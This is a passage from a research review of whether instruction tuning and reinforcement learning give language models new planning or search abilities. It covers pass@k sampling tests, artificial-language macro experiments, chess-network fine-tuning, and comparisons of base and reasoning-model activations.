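| Planning | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Improvising | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The base model failed only on exercises where the tuned model planned. When the researchers ran the same test on the base model, they found that it often planned too, which suggests that a lack of planning doesn't fully explain its failures. They describe two ways in which its planning went wrong.

The first is competing plans. In one exercise, the models had to give a formula for the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The correct formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Both models had features for the "2" in this formula before they wrote it, but the base model also had features for a minus sign, which led it to the wrong formula 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. It must therefore have been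 able to produce the right answer before tuning, but a competing plan prevented it.

The other failure is planning for the wrong target. To form the largest possible number from a list of digits, the tuned model planned to sort them. The base model planned to use Python's "max", which finds the largest item, and never sorted anything. Suppressing the sorting plan made the tuned model fail in the same way as the base model.

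The study concludes that instruction tuning refined planning but did not create it. The tetrahedral example supports this well, because removing just one feature from the base model corrected its answer. The sorting example supports it less well, because the researchers didn't find the correct plan in the base model, even as a weaker alternative. Tuning had therefore given the model a plan it lacked for this exercise, although the model already had the general ability to plan.

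### How far the Gemma result extends

The researchers chose only exercises that the tuned model solves, so its perfect score is guaranteed and the base model could only match it or do worse. This also leaves out exercises that only the base model solves, where tuning might have damaged a plan, and exercises that neither model solves, where a new search procedure would be most useful.

The base model succeeded on 54% of the 13 planning exercises, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 77%. Its better performance on the improvised exercises is less likely to be due to chance. If its six failures were spread at random among the 24 exercises, all six would be in the planning group only about 1.3% of the time. But exercises that call for planning may also be harder in other ways, which could explain the difference.

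The study also used features learned from the base model to describe both versions. Earlier work suggests that such features usually carry over to a tuned model, but they are likely to miss anything that tuning added, which biases the method towards finding that tuning created nothing new. A fairer test would choose tasks before looking at either model's results, learn features from both versions, and compare the internal plans on tasks that both models solve and on those where they differ.

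The finding is also limited to one small model and ordinary instruction tuning. Training on a task that directly requires look-ahead can have a larger effect. On Xu and colleagues' star-shaped maps, GPT-4o without examples or task-specific training beat chance only up to four steps of look-ahead, compared with eight after fine-tuning. Some of this gain may have come from learning how the puzzle works, since adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's limit from five steps to seven. GPT-4o had also already been post-trained, so this isn't a comparison with a base model.

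Long RL on hard problems could encourage planning more than instruction tuning does. In supervised training, the model always continues from the correct earlier text. If it doesn't plan for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training example still supplies "an", and the model can then predict "accountant" without having planned it. In RL, the model has to continue from its own "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that facing the consequences of poor planning in this way may lead models to plan more, but they didn't test this.

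## Testing whether reinforcement learning adds procedures the base model lacks

In Gemma-2-2B, instruction tuning mostly refined planning the base model already did. RL might likewise only make good behaviour more frequent, or it might build procedures the base model lacks. The standard test is to sample the base model many times and see whether it ever does what the tuned model does.

### Sampling the base model many times

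The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

If a base model produces a solution with probability 0.001 per attempt, the solution will usually not appear in a test with 16 attempts. If RL raised that probability to 0.1, the solution would appear in 81% of such tests, and RL would seem to have created it. A test with 1,024 attempts would usually show that the base model could already produce it.

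Researchers don't know p, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random set of k of these attempts would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct attempts out of eight, the estimate for k = 4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

Repeated failure only puts an upper limit on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, p is probably below 0.3%. But a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so no number of failures proves that it can't produce a solution.

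Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. Many of these studies use AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Pass@k also measures only whether answers are correct. If the base model solves a problem with a heuristic and the tuned model solves it by comparing options, pass@k counts both as correct. The test can therefore show that RL added an ability, but identifying the procedure behind it requires examining how the tuned model solves the problems.

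### Evidence that RL amplifies what is already there

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after RL. The tuned models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untuned models caught up as the number of attempts increased and eventually solved more problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 and its tuned version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming problems, a tuned model solved 20, including 19 that its starting model had also solved.

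Lucky guesses probably don't explain this. After removing problems whose answers a model could guess, the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that each model solved. The base model produced at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the tuned model for four of six.

Longer training made the contrast larger. Over 450 steps of GRPO, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On test problems from the same source, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

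Both trends can occur together because RL can make some successes reliable while losing others. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If RL raises the success rate to 90% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40, pass@1 rises to 54% but pass@256 falls to 60%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this pattern "pass@k inversion". It traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where RL commits the model to one approach at the expense of others. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.)

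Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the tuned models' reasoning already existed in the base models. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. On two AIME problems, the base model gave the tuned model's answers about the same perplexity as the most predictable of its own answers. But perplexity averages over every token, so the test could miss a procedure that depends on a few unusual decisions. Two crucial tokens with a probability of 0.001 each would make a solution a million times rarer but raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4%.

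By contrast, a model given supervised training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than the base model at every k. So the base model could learn more than it did from this RL.

For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew what the pretraining data contained. The data included three sets of worked mathematics problems in recognizable formats, two with solutions in code and one with solutions in ordinary language. During RL, the models' outputs quickly converged on one format. Pass@1 rose, but in the main experiment pass@64 declined towards the end.

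RL usually made the most accurate format dominant, but not always. One base model wrote 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in a more accurate one, and RL moved it to the more accurate format. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data, the base model began with similar proportions, but RL moved it to the less accurate format and its final performance was worse. This is strong evidence that RL amplifies patterns from pretraining, though we can infer little from an answer's format about the computation that produced it.

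A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent the loss of variety. Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty kept pass@64 stable, but Yue and colleagues found that adding a weak penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

### A few borrowed decisions

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a tuned model's output a base model needs to reach similar accuracy. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO, which raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model wrote each solution, but the tuned model supplied the token wherever the two models ranked different next tokens highest. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average answer, and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from RL.

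Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the tuned model's habitual opening, raised pass@1 to 13.2%. So part of what looks like a missing ability can come from how the base model begins its answer. Most of the gain came from later tokens, which simple rules failed to reproduce. The tuned model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at typical points lowered its pass@1 to 4.5%.

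With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of problems, the tuned model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead is statistically significant over the tuned model but not quite over the base model. The tuned model's choices can therefore be more useful than its pass@256 suggests, because RL also made its answers less varied.

These results show that the base model can carry out most of the steps in a good solution. RL could still have added something new in how the model chooses those 250 tokens. That addition could be internal search, since a model that compared options internally would differ from the base model mainly at the points where the choice matters.

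### Evidence that RL can add new abilities

Standard mathematics benchmarks may be a poor test for new abilities. If the base model can already solve most of the problems given enough attempts, RL is unlikely to teach it anything new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised this objection and tested it on an artificial task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*.

The experiment used 25 invented string functions with meaningless names, so that a model couldn't know from pretraining what they do. One function, for example, wraps each letter in quotation marks, and another removes repeated letters. Rejection fine-tuning first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. RL then trained the model to apply two functions in a row, rewarding it when the final string was correct. The tests used functions that were absent from the RL stage.

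After RL on chains of only two functions, accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. RL on single functions left accuracy on the longer chains near zero. Rejection fine-tuning on chains of two improved accuracy on chains of three by less than one percentage point. RL improved pass@k most on problems where the starting model's pass@k was close to zero.

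The skill partly carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned Countdown's basic operations, but had practised combining skills only on strings, scored 35% on the puzzle's third difficulty level.

This result is good evidence that RL taught the model to chain functions more reliably, but it is less clear that RL created the ability. Llama's pretraining data contains many nested functions in ordinary code, and nobody outside Meta knows exactly what the data includes. The comparison with rejection fine-tuning is also imperfect, because that method trained on a fixed set of answers while RL kept generating new ones.

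The ProRL study (2025) similarly argued that prolonged RL can make problems solvable that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL's gains appeared on tasks where the base model was weak, such as puzzles about shapes made of letters. It also reports a sharper change on one family of artificial problems, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem before RL and solved every test problem after RL in several stages. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so this isn't a comparison with a base model, and 128 attempts would often miss a solution that has a 0.001 probability per attempt.

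The stages probably matter. Under ordinary RL, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, so *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that something else must first make those problems solvable for the model. Training on easier problems can do this if they require the same skill.

The training tasks also have to require the right combination of skills. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on data structure operations, such as adding items to a list and removing them. RL on single operations gave little improvement on sequences of operations, while RL on sequences improved performance on both. RL on sequences also generalized better to longer sequences than supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, which performed well only at lengths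 close to those in training.

### A language with known rules

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, designed a task for which they knew all the pretraining data and could check every step the model wrote. The task uses an artificial language of 20 letters. Each letter can be replaced by any of one to three strings, and each string can replace only one letter. Replacing a letter with one of its strings is an expansion, and the reverse is a contraction.

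The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions. Each step in a chain applied one rule, and the chains had no goal. In the RL stage, the model had to contract a long string to the single letter from which the researchers had built it. It received a reward of 1 if its output was a properly formatted chain ending in the right letter, whether or not the steps in between followed the rules.

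The model could write at most 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, a solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit. Each further level adds one step, so from difficulty 2 upwards the model has to use fewer steps than that method requires. The model was trained with RL on difficulties 1 to 3 and tested on 1 to 5.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of the 16 test problems at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2, one at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. The 16,384 failures at each of the two hardest levels put its average chance of success per attempt there below about 0.02%. After RL, the model could reliably solve problems at these levels with 16 attempts. Even at that upper limit, the base model would solve only about 0.3% of them in 16 attempts.

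The model managed this by combining steps. Suppose the rules allow these contractions: dff to b, ae to c, and bc to a. Reducing dffae to a then takes three steps:

dffae → bae → bc → a

The researchers use the term "macro contraction" for a single step that combines two successive contractions, such as *bae* to *a*. A parallel contraction, such as *dffae* to *bc*, performs two independent contractions at once. Neither kind appeared in the pretraining data. Any other step that doesn't follow a rule counts as spurious.

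Early in RL, successful solutions consisted mostly of single contractions, which the model learned to apply more reliably. Macros began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook single contractions near iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions spread later. New macros appeared fastest around iteration 10,000, and by the end most macro steps reused macros the model had produced earlier.

During RL, the software chose each token from the model's five most likely options, so every macro first appeared as a series of tokens that were fairly likely for the model at that point in training. Training on easier problems changed which steps were likely, which eventually made the hard problems solvable without the base model first having to solve one by luck.

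### The comparison with rejection fine-tuning

The same study trained another copy of the base model by rejection fine-tuning, using the same problems and fresh answers from the current model. This copy improved faster than the RL-trained one at first but then levelled off. The gap between the two was largest on the hardest problems.

Rejection fine-tuning also produced macros, but fewer than GRPO did, and it produced many more spurious steps. It copies any spurious steps in a successful attempt, whereas GRPO also learns from failures. RL did better here because it removed bad shortcuts more effectively, not because it tried more shortcuts.

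The pretraining data also made a large difference. In the main experiment, the researchers gave contractions four times the usual weight when generating the random chains, so the data contained more contractions and longer runs of them. If three expansions and one contraction were possible, for example, the chance of a contraction was 4/7 instead of 1/4. With low weights, RL never reliably led to macro or parallel steps.

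To separate the two effects, the researchers created data with as many contractions as an intermediate version but fewer in a row. RL then performed about as badly as it did with no extra weight. The base model needed practice at making contractions in a row, which RL could then compress into shorter steps. Two base models can therefore have equal experience of all the basic steps and still respond very differently to the same RL.

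### Shortcuts in a language model

A macro in the artificial language is a fixed string, so the small model might have memorized a list of useful ones. To test whether RL can teach something more general, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values through operations such as "and" and "or". They replaced the names of the operations with arbitrary tokens and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to remove one operation at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

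The supervised model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits in four groups of increasing difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro and contained only correct steps.

The macros also worked with new variables. The table shows how often the model correctly applied four of them when they applied. None of the four appeared in the supervised training. In the formulas, X and Y can be any expressions, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true.

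| Shortcut | Required during RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

Success on the third shortcut suggests that the model learned an operation it could extend to a similar case. But Qwen3-4B may have known such simplifications from pretraining and connected them to the new tokens. The renaming makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. The small model is clearer evidence that RL added something, because its pretraining data was known and contained no shortcuts.

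### New procedures, but not necessarily search

These experiments are strong evidence that RL does more than change how often a model produces complete solutions it already had. But the new procedures look more like compiled rules than search. A macro maps a pattern directly to a result without requiring the model to generate or evaluate alternatives, so it counts as a heuristic even though it replaces several steps of reasoning.

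The failure on the last circuit shortcut supports this reading. In (X ∧ Y) ∨ X, the value of Y does not affect the result, so a model that tried out simplifications and checked them should have found this shortcut. The three shortcuts the model did use all remove a part whose value never changes. This suggests it had learned a family of related rules rather than a general method for finding shortcuts.

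The task also favoured rules over written search, because under a strict token limit a model gains by skipping steps and loses by writing out alternatives. RL with a higher token limit and problems where a wrong first choice is penalised might produce a different result.

The model could still have done some internal search when choosing which contraction to apply. In one version of the language, the string dfflgj allows two overlapping contractions. Contracting dff gives llgj, while contracting fflgj gives ds, and one of them may lead to a dead end. Either looking ahead or a learned preference for certain patterns would help the model choose. The researchers checked the written steps and not the activations, so their results can't distinguish between the two. The reward couldn't distinguish between them either, so the kind of thinking that RL reinforces may depend on what the model started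 with, as the forum post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* notes.

Yuan and colleagues' function-chaining task doesn't require search, since the model only has to apply each function in order. He and colleagues' lists of operations don't require it either. Countdown normally requires trying different combinations, but an accuracy of 35% doesn't show how the model found its answers.

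### RL on a chess network that imitates search

Chess is a more direct test because the starting network may already look ahead. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) used RL to fine-tune a larger version of Leela's search-imitating network to choose good moves in a single forward pass. The network trained on games against itself, with no tree search.

After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. The gains were larger on difficult puzzles, such as positions with a forced checkmate in four moves, where accuracy rose from 77% to 81%.

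Almost all the improvement came from moves that the original network had nearly chosen. It had picked a wrong move in 6,840 positions, and in 71% of these it ranked the right move second. The researchers report how often RL corrected the mistake:

| Probability the original network gave the right move | Positions | Corrected by RL |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 390 | None |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,345 | About 4% |
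| 0.15 to 0.3 | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 0.3 | 2,208 | About 41% |

Miłosz and colleagues call this "near-miss promotion". If RL had taught the network a better search, it should have found at least some good moves that the original network had almost ruled out. But any small adjustment would correct close decisions first, and this training was short, used low learning rates and penalized moving away from the original network. Longer or less restricted RL might find those unlikely moves.

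The researchers suspected that the original network often finds the winning move in its middle layers and then overrides it, and that RL makes this less common. Sandmann and colleagues had observed the same overriding of winning moves in the smaller version. The pattern of corrections fits this explanation, but that pattern comes only from the network's final outputs. Testing the explanation would require comparing the layers before and after training.

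## Finding what reasoning training changed inside the model

The chess network's outputs couldn't show whether RL had changed its look-ahead or only how its last layers used the result. For language models, researchers have compared the internals of the base and reasoning-trained versions. Fine-tuning usually keeps a model's architecture, so layer 10 produces activations of the same size in both versions, and a researcher can add an activation pattern from one to the other.

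The simplest such pattern is a direction, the difference between a model's average activations just before some behaviour and its average elsewhere. Researchers add it to the activations to steer a model, as in the rhyme experiments. A probe can estimate when a model is about to use a skill, and a statistical model of how activations change from sentence to sentence can detect changes that span a whole answer. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* uses a crosscoder, a network that describes two models' activations with one shared list of features.

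Many of the models in this research never went through RL themselves. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely by RL, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach smaller "distilled" models to reproduce R1's answers. A change inside a distilled model is direct evidence about supervised copying, but only indirect evidence about Udell's claim (c), which concerns RL.

### A backtracking direction in the base model

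A model backtracks when it drops a line of written reasoning and tries another, often starting with "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled model, and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They collected 300 answers from the distilled model, had GPT-4o mark the backtracking in them, and ran both models over the same text. The most effective direction came from layer 10 of 32, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, which is usually the start of the previous sentence.

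The direction from the base model's activations made the distilled model backtrack about as well as the direction from the distilled model's own activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

Distillation therefore seems to have taught the model to respond in a new way to information that the base model already represents. It's unclear what that information is, but it's probably something more abstract than words like "wait", such as doubt about the current approach, because the direction doesn't directly make those words more likely. The direction was also active in much of the text where no backtracking followed, and some backtracking occurred when it was inactive. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several heuristics that trigger backtracking together. They tested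 only one distilled model.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from base-model skills

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to turn base models into reasoning models by steering alone. They used nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their method has three steps:

1. Sort the sentences in a reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 categories according to its activations. One category was "applying known formulas", for example.
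2. For each category, train a direction that pushes the base model towards what the reasoning model would write.
3. Let the base model write an answer while the reasoning model reads along. Where the two prefer different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations select a category, and the software adds that category's direction to the base model.

The researchers then measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

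gap recovered = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the average was about 76% for the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained with RL directly from their base models, with only 5–12% of tokens steered. The paper gives an average of 11% for distilled models, but its results for the four distilled pairs average about 8% and reach 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. QwQ-32B, which was trained first on reasoning examples with supervision and then with RL, averaged 20%.

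Three of the reasoning models started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes for a cleaner comparison. It solves about 61% of the problems in MATH500 without steering:

| Reasoning model | Training | Its own accuracy | Steered base model | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 95.8% | 81.8% | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Supervised copying | 97.5% | 66.4% | 15% | 23% |
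| QwQ-32B | Supervised, then RL | 98.3% | 66.3% | 14% | 23% |

Tests on two of the RL pairs showed that the choice of category, direction and position affects how well steering works. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets, but choosing categories at random recovered only 20–28%, and steering in random directions made the base model worse. Steering at random positions made the 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly worse and recovered 28% of the gap for the 32-billion-parameter model.

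Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation changes the skills themselves. The comparison between training methods supports this. But for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter RL models, the method recovered only about half of the gap on the two harder problem sets, so something other than timing may matter more in larger models.

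The timing rule also uses the whole RL-trained model rather than a small rule extracted from it. The model processes every token and determines both where to steer and which category to use. The paper calls this part a "heuristic", but it would include any internal search that RL had added.

Part of the gap may also come from how an answer begins rather than from timing skills. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that RL-trained models differ most from their base models in the first few tokens of an answer. For Qwen3-14B, RL added little accuracy once the base model started with a suitable phrase.

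Zhang and colleagues had a base model take about 4% of its tokens from a version trained by RL alone. They found that choosing the right token was harder than finding where to substitute it. The base model's own confidence already indicated where RL had changed its predictions most. The base model solved 14.7% of problems when it opened with "Alright" and used its own most likely token at each point of disagreement, compared with 18.4% using the RL model's tokens. In successful answers to 19 hard problems, about three quarters of the tokens taken from the RL model were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% were openings or pauses such as "Wait".

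### Changes across whole answers

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, looked for changes in how activations develop over an answer. They compared three distilled models (with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and QwQ-32B with their base models. For each sentence, they recorded the activations at its last token and compressed them into a short list of numbers, z. They then fitted a statistical model in which an answer moves between a few hidden states, each with its own rule for predicting the next sentence:

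next z = A(state) × z + b(state) + noise

The fitted model also includes the probability of moving from any state to any other. Some states matched recognizable kinds of work. In the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, one state contained 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work.

The reasoning models switched between states less randomly than their base models, which was the most consistent difference. On a measure where 0 means completely random switching, the average rose from 0.39 to 0.61 for the smallest pair, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 for the largest. Other changes varied between models. On grade-school problems that both versions solved, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model stayed in one state for 8.7 sentences on average, compared with 2.9 for its base model.

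These figures come from each model's own answers, so if a reasoning model writes longer passages of checking, its activations will stay in a "checking" state for longer, whatever mechanism produced the text. Running both models over the same answers, as Ward and colleagues did, would help separate a change in the text from a change in how the model processes it.

Harrasse and colleagues report two tests of whether the states matter. In one, the state-swap test, they shuffled the prediction rules among the states, and predictions became substantially worse for all the models and datasets. This shows that the states describe different patterns of movement, but not that the network uses them, because the swap changed the fitted statistical model and not the network.

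The transplant test did change the base model's activations. Every 20 tokens, the software estimated the base model's current state, looked up the state the reasoning model would most likely enter next, and shifted the activations toward it. The researchers tried this on the 1.5- and 8-billion-parameter pairs, using problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, the base models solved between 22% and 60% of these problems at least once in eight attempts, depending on the model and dataset.

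Some of these successes would probably have happened without steering. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time will often fail all eight attempts, but it still has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight new ones. The study doesn't report new unsteered attempts on these problems, so the number of successes due to steering is unknown.

The study suggests that RL could produce lasting states because it rewards whole answers, which favours sticking with a strategy. But most of the reasoning models in the study were distilled. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 of R1's answers also increased the number of states it used within the first quarter of training. Supervised copying can therefore produce at least part of the pattern, though RL may have shaped the answers being copied.

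### How the findings fit together

Ward and colleagues say that distillation reuses what the base model has, while Venhoff and colleagues say that it changes the model's skills. Their results agree for a pair of models both studied, Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version. In one study, steering the base model never made it backtrack, and in the other, steering recovered essentially none of the accuracy gap between the two models. The base model seems to represent the relevant information but lack the connection that turns it into behaviour, which distillation adds.

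The transplant result is harder to reconcile with this. On the same base model, the transplant appeared to solve 28–46% of the selected problems. But Venhoff and colleagues gave the steered model one attempt at every problem in a test set, while the transplant test counted any success in eight attempts at problems chosen because of earlier failures. Without new unsteered attempts for comparison, it is unclear how many of those successes came from retrying alone, so the two results may not conflict.

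The wider reorganization is compatible with both accounts. A model would move between states differently if it had gained new skills, but also if it had learned only when to use skills it already had, such as calculating and checking.

### Whether timing a skill amounts to search

When a model reaches a possible answer and writes "Wait", it may have estimated that its current approach is likely to fail and that another looks better. In that case, the timing of the "Wait" is part of a search. But the model may instead have learned to write "Wait" after any possible answer, which would be a heuristic.

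The clearest evidence for a heuristic comes from a distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on for its base model. The add-on approximates what fine-tuning changed in the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. In one problem, the model reached the correct answer, 70, and then wrote "Wait". The features that produced "Wait" received no meaningful input from the "70", and the researchers found no features in the add-on for checking the answer or expressing doubt.

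About 2.5% of the add-on's features accounted for this kind of hesitation. Removing them shortened answers by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. Much of the hesitation was therefore unnecessary. However, the add-on leaves out changes to attention, and the base model's own layers might already do some checking.

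Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues found a stronger link to evaluation in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026). They studied two models whose training included RL, Qwen 3 32B and Olmo 3 32B Think, and one distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Whenever a model proposed an answer, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then computed a direction from the difference between its activations at high and low confidence.

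Steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait" or something similar by 36–42 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22–34 points. This is consistent with an internal evaluation influencing when the model backtracks. But confidence only weakly predicted whether a model would stop, with a correlation of 0.15. About 87% of answers contained only one distinct result, which the models proposed repeatedly, so most of this backtracking was rechecking one candidate rather than choosing between several.

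A small RL experiment improved models' play without any sign of improving their strategic understanding. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. The trained models chose a best move 27–76% of the time, compared with 0.4–8% for the original models in the same answer format. In the best model, a probe for identifying the strategic situation, such as having to block, scored 0.861 before RL and 0.856 after, where 0.5 is chance.

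The models also chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored boards only about 57% of the time. A player that looks ahead should be more consistent, except where several moves are equally good. But the probes read activations only at the end of the prompt, so they would miss any search that developed while the model wrote its response. Search also offers little advantage in tic-tac-toe.

A model can still search in the text it writes by following a learned heuristic for when to backtrack. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model that looks for a path through a map. Supervised training on the shortest paths need not teach it how to leave a dead end, because those examples contain none. RL can teach it this, because its own failed attempts do run into dead ends. The model learns probabilities for moving forwards or back, and applying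 them at each step leads it to explore alternative paths.

Researchers could test whether a model backtracks by reflex or in response to the quality of the work by giving it two half-finished solutions with closely matched wording, only one of which leads to a dead end. A model that backtracks by reflex would do so about equally often in both. Backtracking more often from the dead end would show that the model detects trouble, though it could do this with a heuristic for spotting errors rather than internal search.

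A stricter test would edit the activations to make one alternative look more promising, leave the text unchanged, and check whether the model switches to that alternative. The Sokoban network passed a similar test. When Taufeeque and colleagues reversed the signal that marked a dead end, the network often kept a path it would otherwise have dropped. Lowering a language model's confidence makes it more likely to backtrack, but none of these experiments shows that the model then compares options to choose its next approach.

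Researchers could also replace the RL model's timing with that of a small classifier that uses only surface features of the text. If the steered base model did just as well, we would not need to assume that the timing involves search. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related comparison, in which only words such as "Wait" are inserted into the base model's output, either where the RL model would use them or equally often at places chosen by a fixed rule. For claim (c), the best models for all these tests are pairs like Open-Reasoner-Zero and its base model, which differ only in RL training.

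## Telling search in written reasoning from search in the activations

A model can search in its written reasoning even if each forward pass only follows a simple rule about what to write next.

Suppose a model playing the number puzzle Countdown has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. It might write that 25 + 30 + 3 + 4 = 62, which is too high. It might then start again with 30 − 25 = 5, add 3 to get 8, and multiply by 4 to reach 32. The text now contains two candidates, a test of each against the target, and a choice based on the results. Each forward pass only had to do a small step, such as adding numbers, comparing a result with 32, or starting again after the words "too high". The failed attempt stays in the text, so the activations don't have to hold two candidates at once.

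There are at most 1,152 ways to play out a puzzle with four numbers if every intermediate result has to be a positive whole number. A model will usually write out only a few of them, so it matters which ones it tries. It could pick them with a heuristic or by looking ahead inside the forward pass.

### Habits that let a model gain from RL

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the RL method PPO to train two base models of similar size on Countdown puzzles. Both models did poorly at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

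The researchers looked for the cause in four habits of written reasoning:

- verification, or checking intermediate results
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or aiming for a useful intermediate result
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before RL, Qwen already did all four more often than Llama. As Qwen improved during RL, it verified and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout.

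Two models from different developers differ in many ways, so the researchers also changed the habits directly. Before RL, they briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits, a step they call priming. Llama primed with examples that included backtracking improved greatly during RL and matched or exceeded Qwen. Priming worked just as well when all the solutions reached wrong answers, as long as they showed the right habits. Priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length as the real examples, left Llama at about 30–35%.

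The habits can also come from pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the four habits, and RL then improved Llama about as much as it improved Qwen. Similar text without the habits gave little benefit.

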